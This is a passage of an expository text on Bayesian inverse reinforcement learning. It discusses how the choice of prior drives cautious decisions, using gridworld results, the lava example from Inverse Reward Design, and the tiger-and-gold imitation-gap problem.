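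Bajgar and colleagues give a similar example using QVIRL. In a small gridworld with γ = 0.8, the agent knows all the rewards almost exactly except for one tile, whose reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which doesn't show whether an agent in the bottom right corner should cut through the unknown tile or go around it.

| How the agent values rewards | Value of crossing the tile | Choice |
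|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 8.0, against 5.2 for going round | Cross |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | 2.7 | Go round |

The penalty for crossing is 5.3, which suggests a posterior standard deviation of about 3 for the tile. The demonstration therefore narrowed the prior a good deal, but the decision still depends on the prior's width. With the same mean and half the posterior standard deviation, the agent would have crossed. If the prior standard deviation had been 1, the penalty would have been at most about 2, and the agent would probably have taken the short cut after seeing the same behaviour.

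Caution made less difference in their tests on 100 random grids. The cautious policies maximised the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior. Returns were scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. With ValueWalk's samples, caution raised that average from 59.9 to 62.1 and barely changed the true return, which went from 75.4 to 75.8. With QVIRL, it raised the average from 49.0 to 49.7 but lowered the true return from 70.8 to 66.9.

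The policy that was actually best scored only −4.1 in the worst tenth because it did not avoid states the demonstrations had not covered. The posterior for those states was close to the prior, so a cautious agent would have rejected the best policy mainly because of the prior.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an influential early argument for this kind of caution, treats even a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. In its example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and never thinks of lava. The paper assumes that the engineer probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The robot infers a distribution over the rewards the engineer might have intended, then plans for the worst case among a set of samples from it.

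The training maps contained no lava, so any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The lava reward is therefore unidentified, and the robot's uncertainty about it comes straight from the prior. In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test maps, a robot that took the written reward literally often drove into it, while the cautious robot mostly avoided it. The cautious robot mostly avoided lava even when it had no lava sensor, only raw measurements that looked unlike anything in training. Both robots did worse when the engineer wrote the reward in terms of a classifier's output. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot did worse because inference was harder from terrain the classifier had already labelled than from raw measurements.

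### The objection that the prior is arbitrary

When the data don't identify a feature's reward, the analyst's choice of prior determines how cautious the agent is about that feature. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* avoids lava, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. Planning for the worst sample adds another arbitrary choice, the number of samples. If the reward for lava has an N(0, 1) prior, the worst of 10 samples averages about −1.5 and the worst of 1,000 about −3.2, so drawing more samples makes the robot more cautious.

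The zero point of the reward also matters. Adding the same amount to every option's reward within a sample never changes which option has the highest expected reward, but it can change which has the best worst case if the amount differs between samples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if one option's reward is fixed at zero in every sample, a robot choosing by worst case picks that option unless another is better in every sample. Of the several reference points they tried, typical behaviour in training worked best, though they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

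Defenders of such priors can reply that some problems have no solution without one. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows et al., 2024) studies agents that have less information than the expert they learn from. In one of its problems, there is gold worth 10 behind one door and a tiger worth −100 behind another. The expert knows where the gold is and goes straight to it. The agent lacks this information but can listen for the tiger, which reduces its reward by 1. Since the expert never listens, the demonstrations contain no information about the penalty for listening, and an agent that copies the expert opens a door at random.

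Vuorio and colleagues put a prior on the reward for listening, expressed as a fraction k of the highest possible reward. When the mean of this prior is low, the agent hardly listens at all. As the mean approaches 1, the agent listens more and finds the gold more often, but at exactly 1 it listens forever. They leave the design of such priors to the people working on each problem, and their agent has to know in advance which actions are safe ways to explore.

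An agent that maximises expected reward instead of acting cautiously has the same problem. It still relies on the prior mean, which is just as arbitrary for an unidentified feature as the prior variance.

A more practical reply is to ask the designer follow-up questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect to be the key to making good use of the posterior. The identification split narrows down which questions are worth asking. For example, a single question about lava would help the robot in a way that more demonstrations on dirt and grass would not.

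When nobody can answer, the analyst can still work out how much the prior would have to change to change the decision. In the tiger problem, suppose that listening once always reveals the right door. Guessing has an expected return of −45γ, and listening first has a return of 10γ minus the cost of listening, so listening is better at any cost below 55γ. With γ = 0.9, this threshold is 49.5, nearly fifty times the true cost. Two analysts could therefore disagree widely about the cost and both still tell the agent to listen. In the gridworld with the unknown tile, by contrast, a factor of two in the posterior width was enough to change the route.
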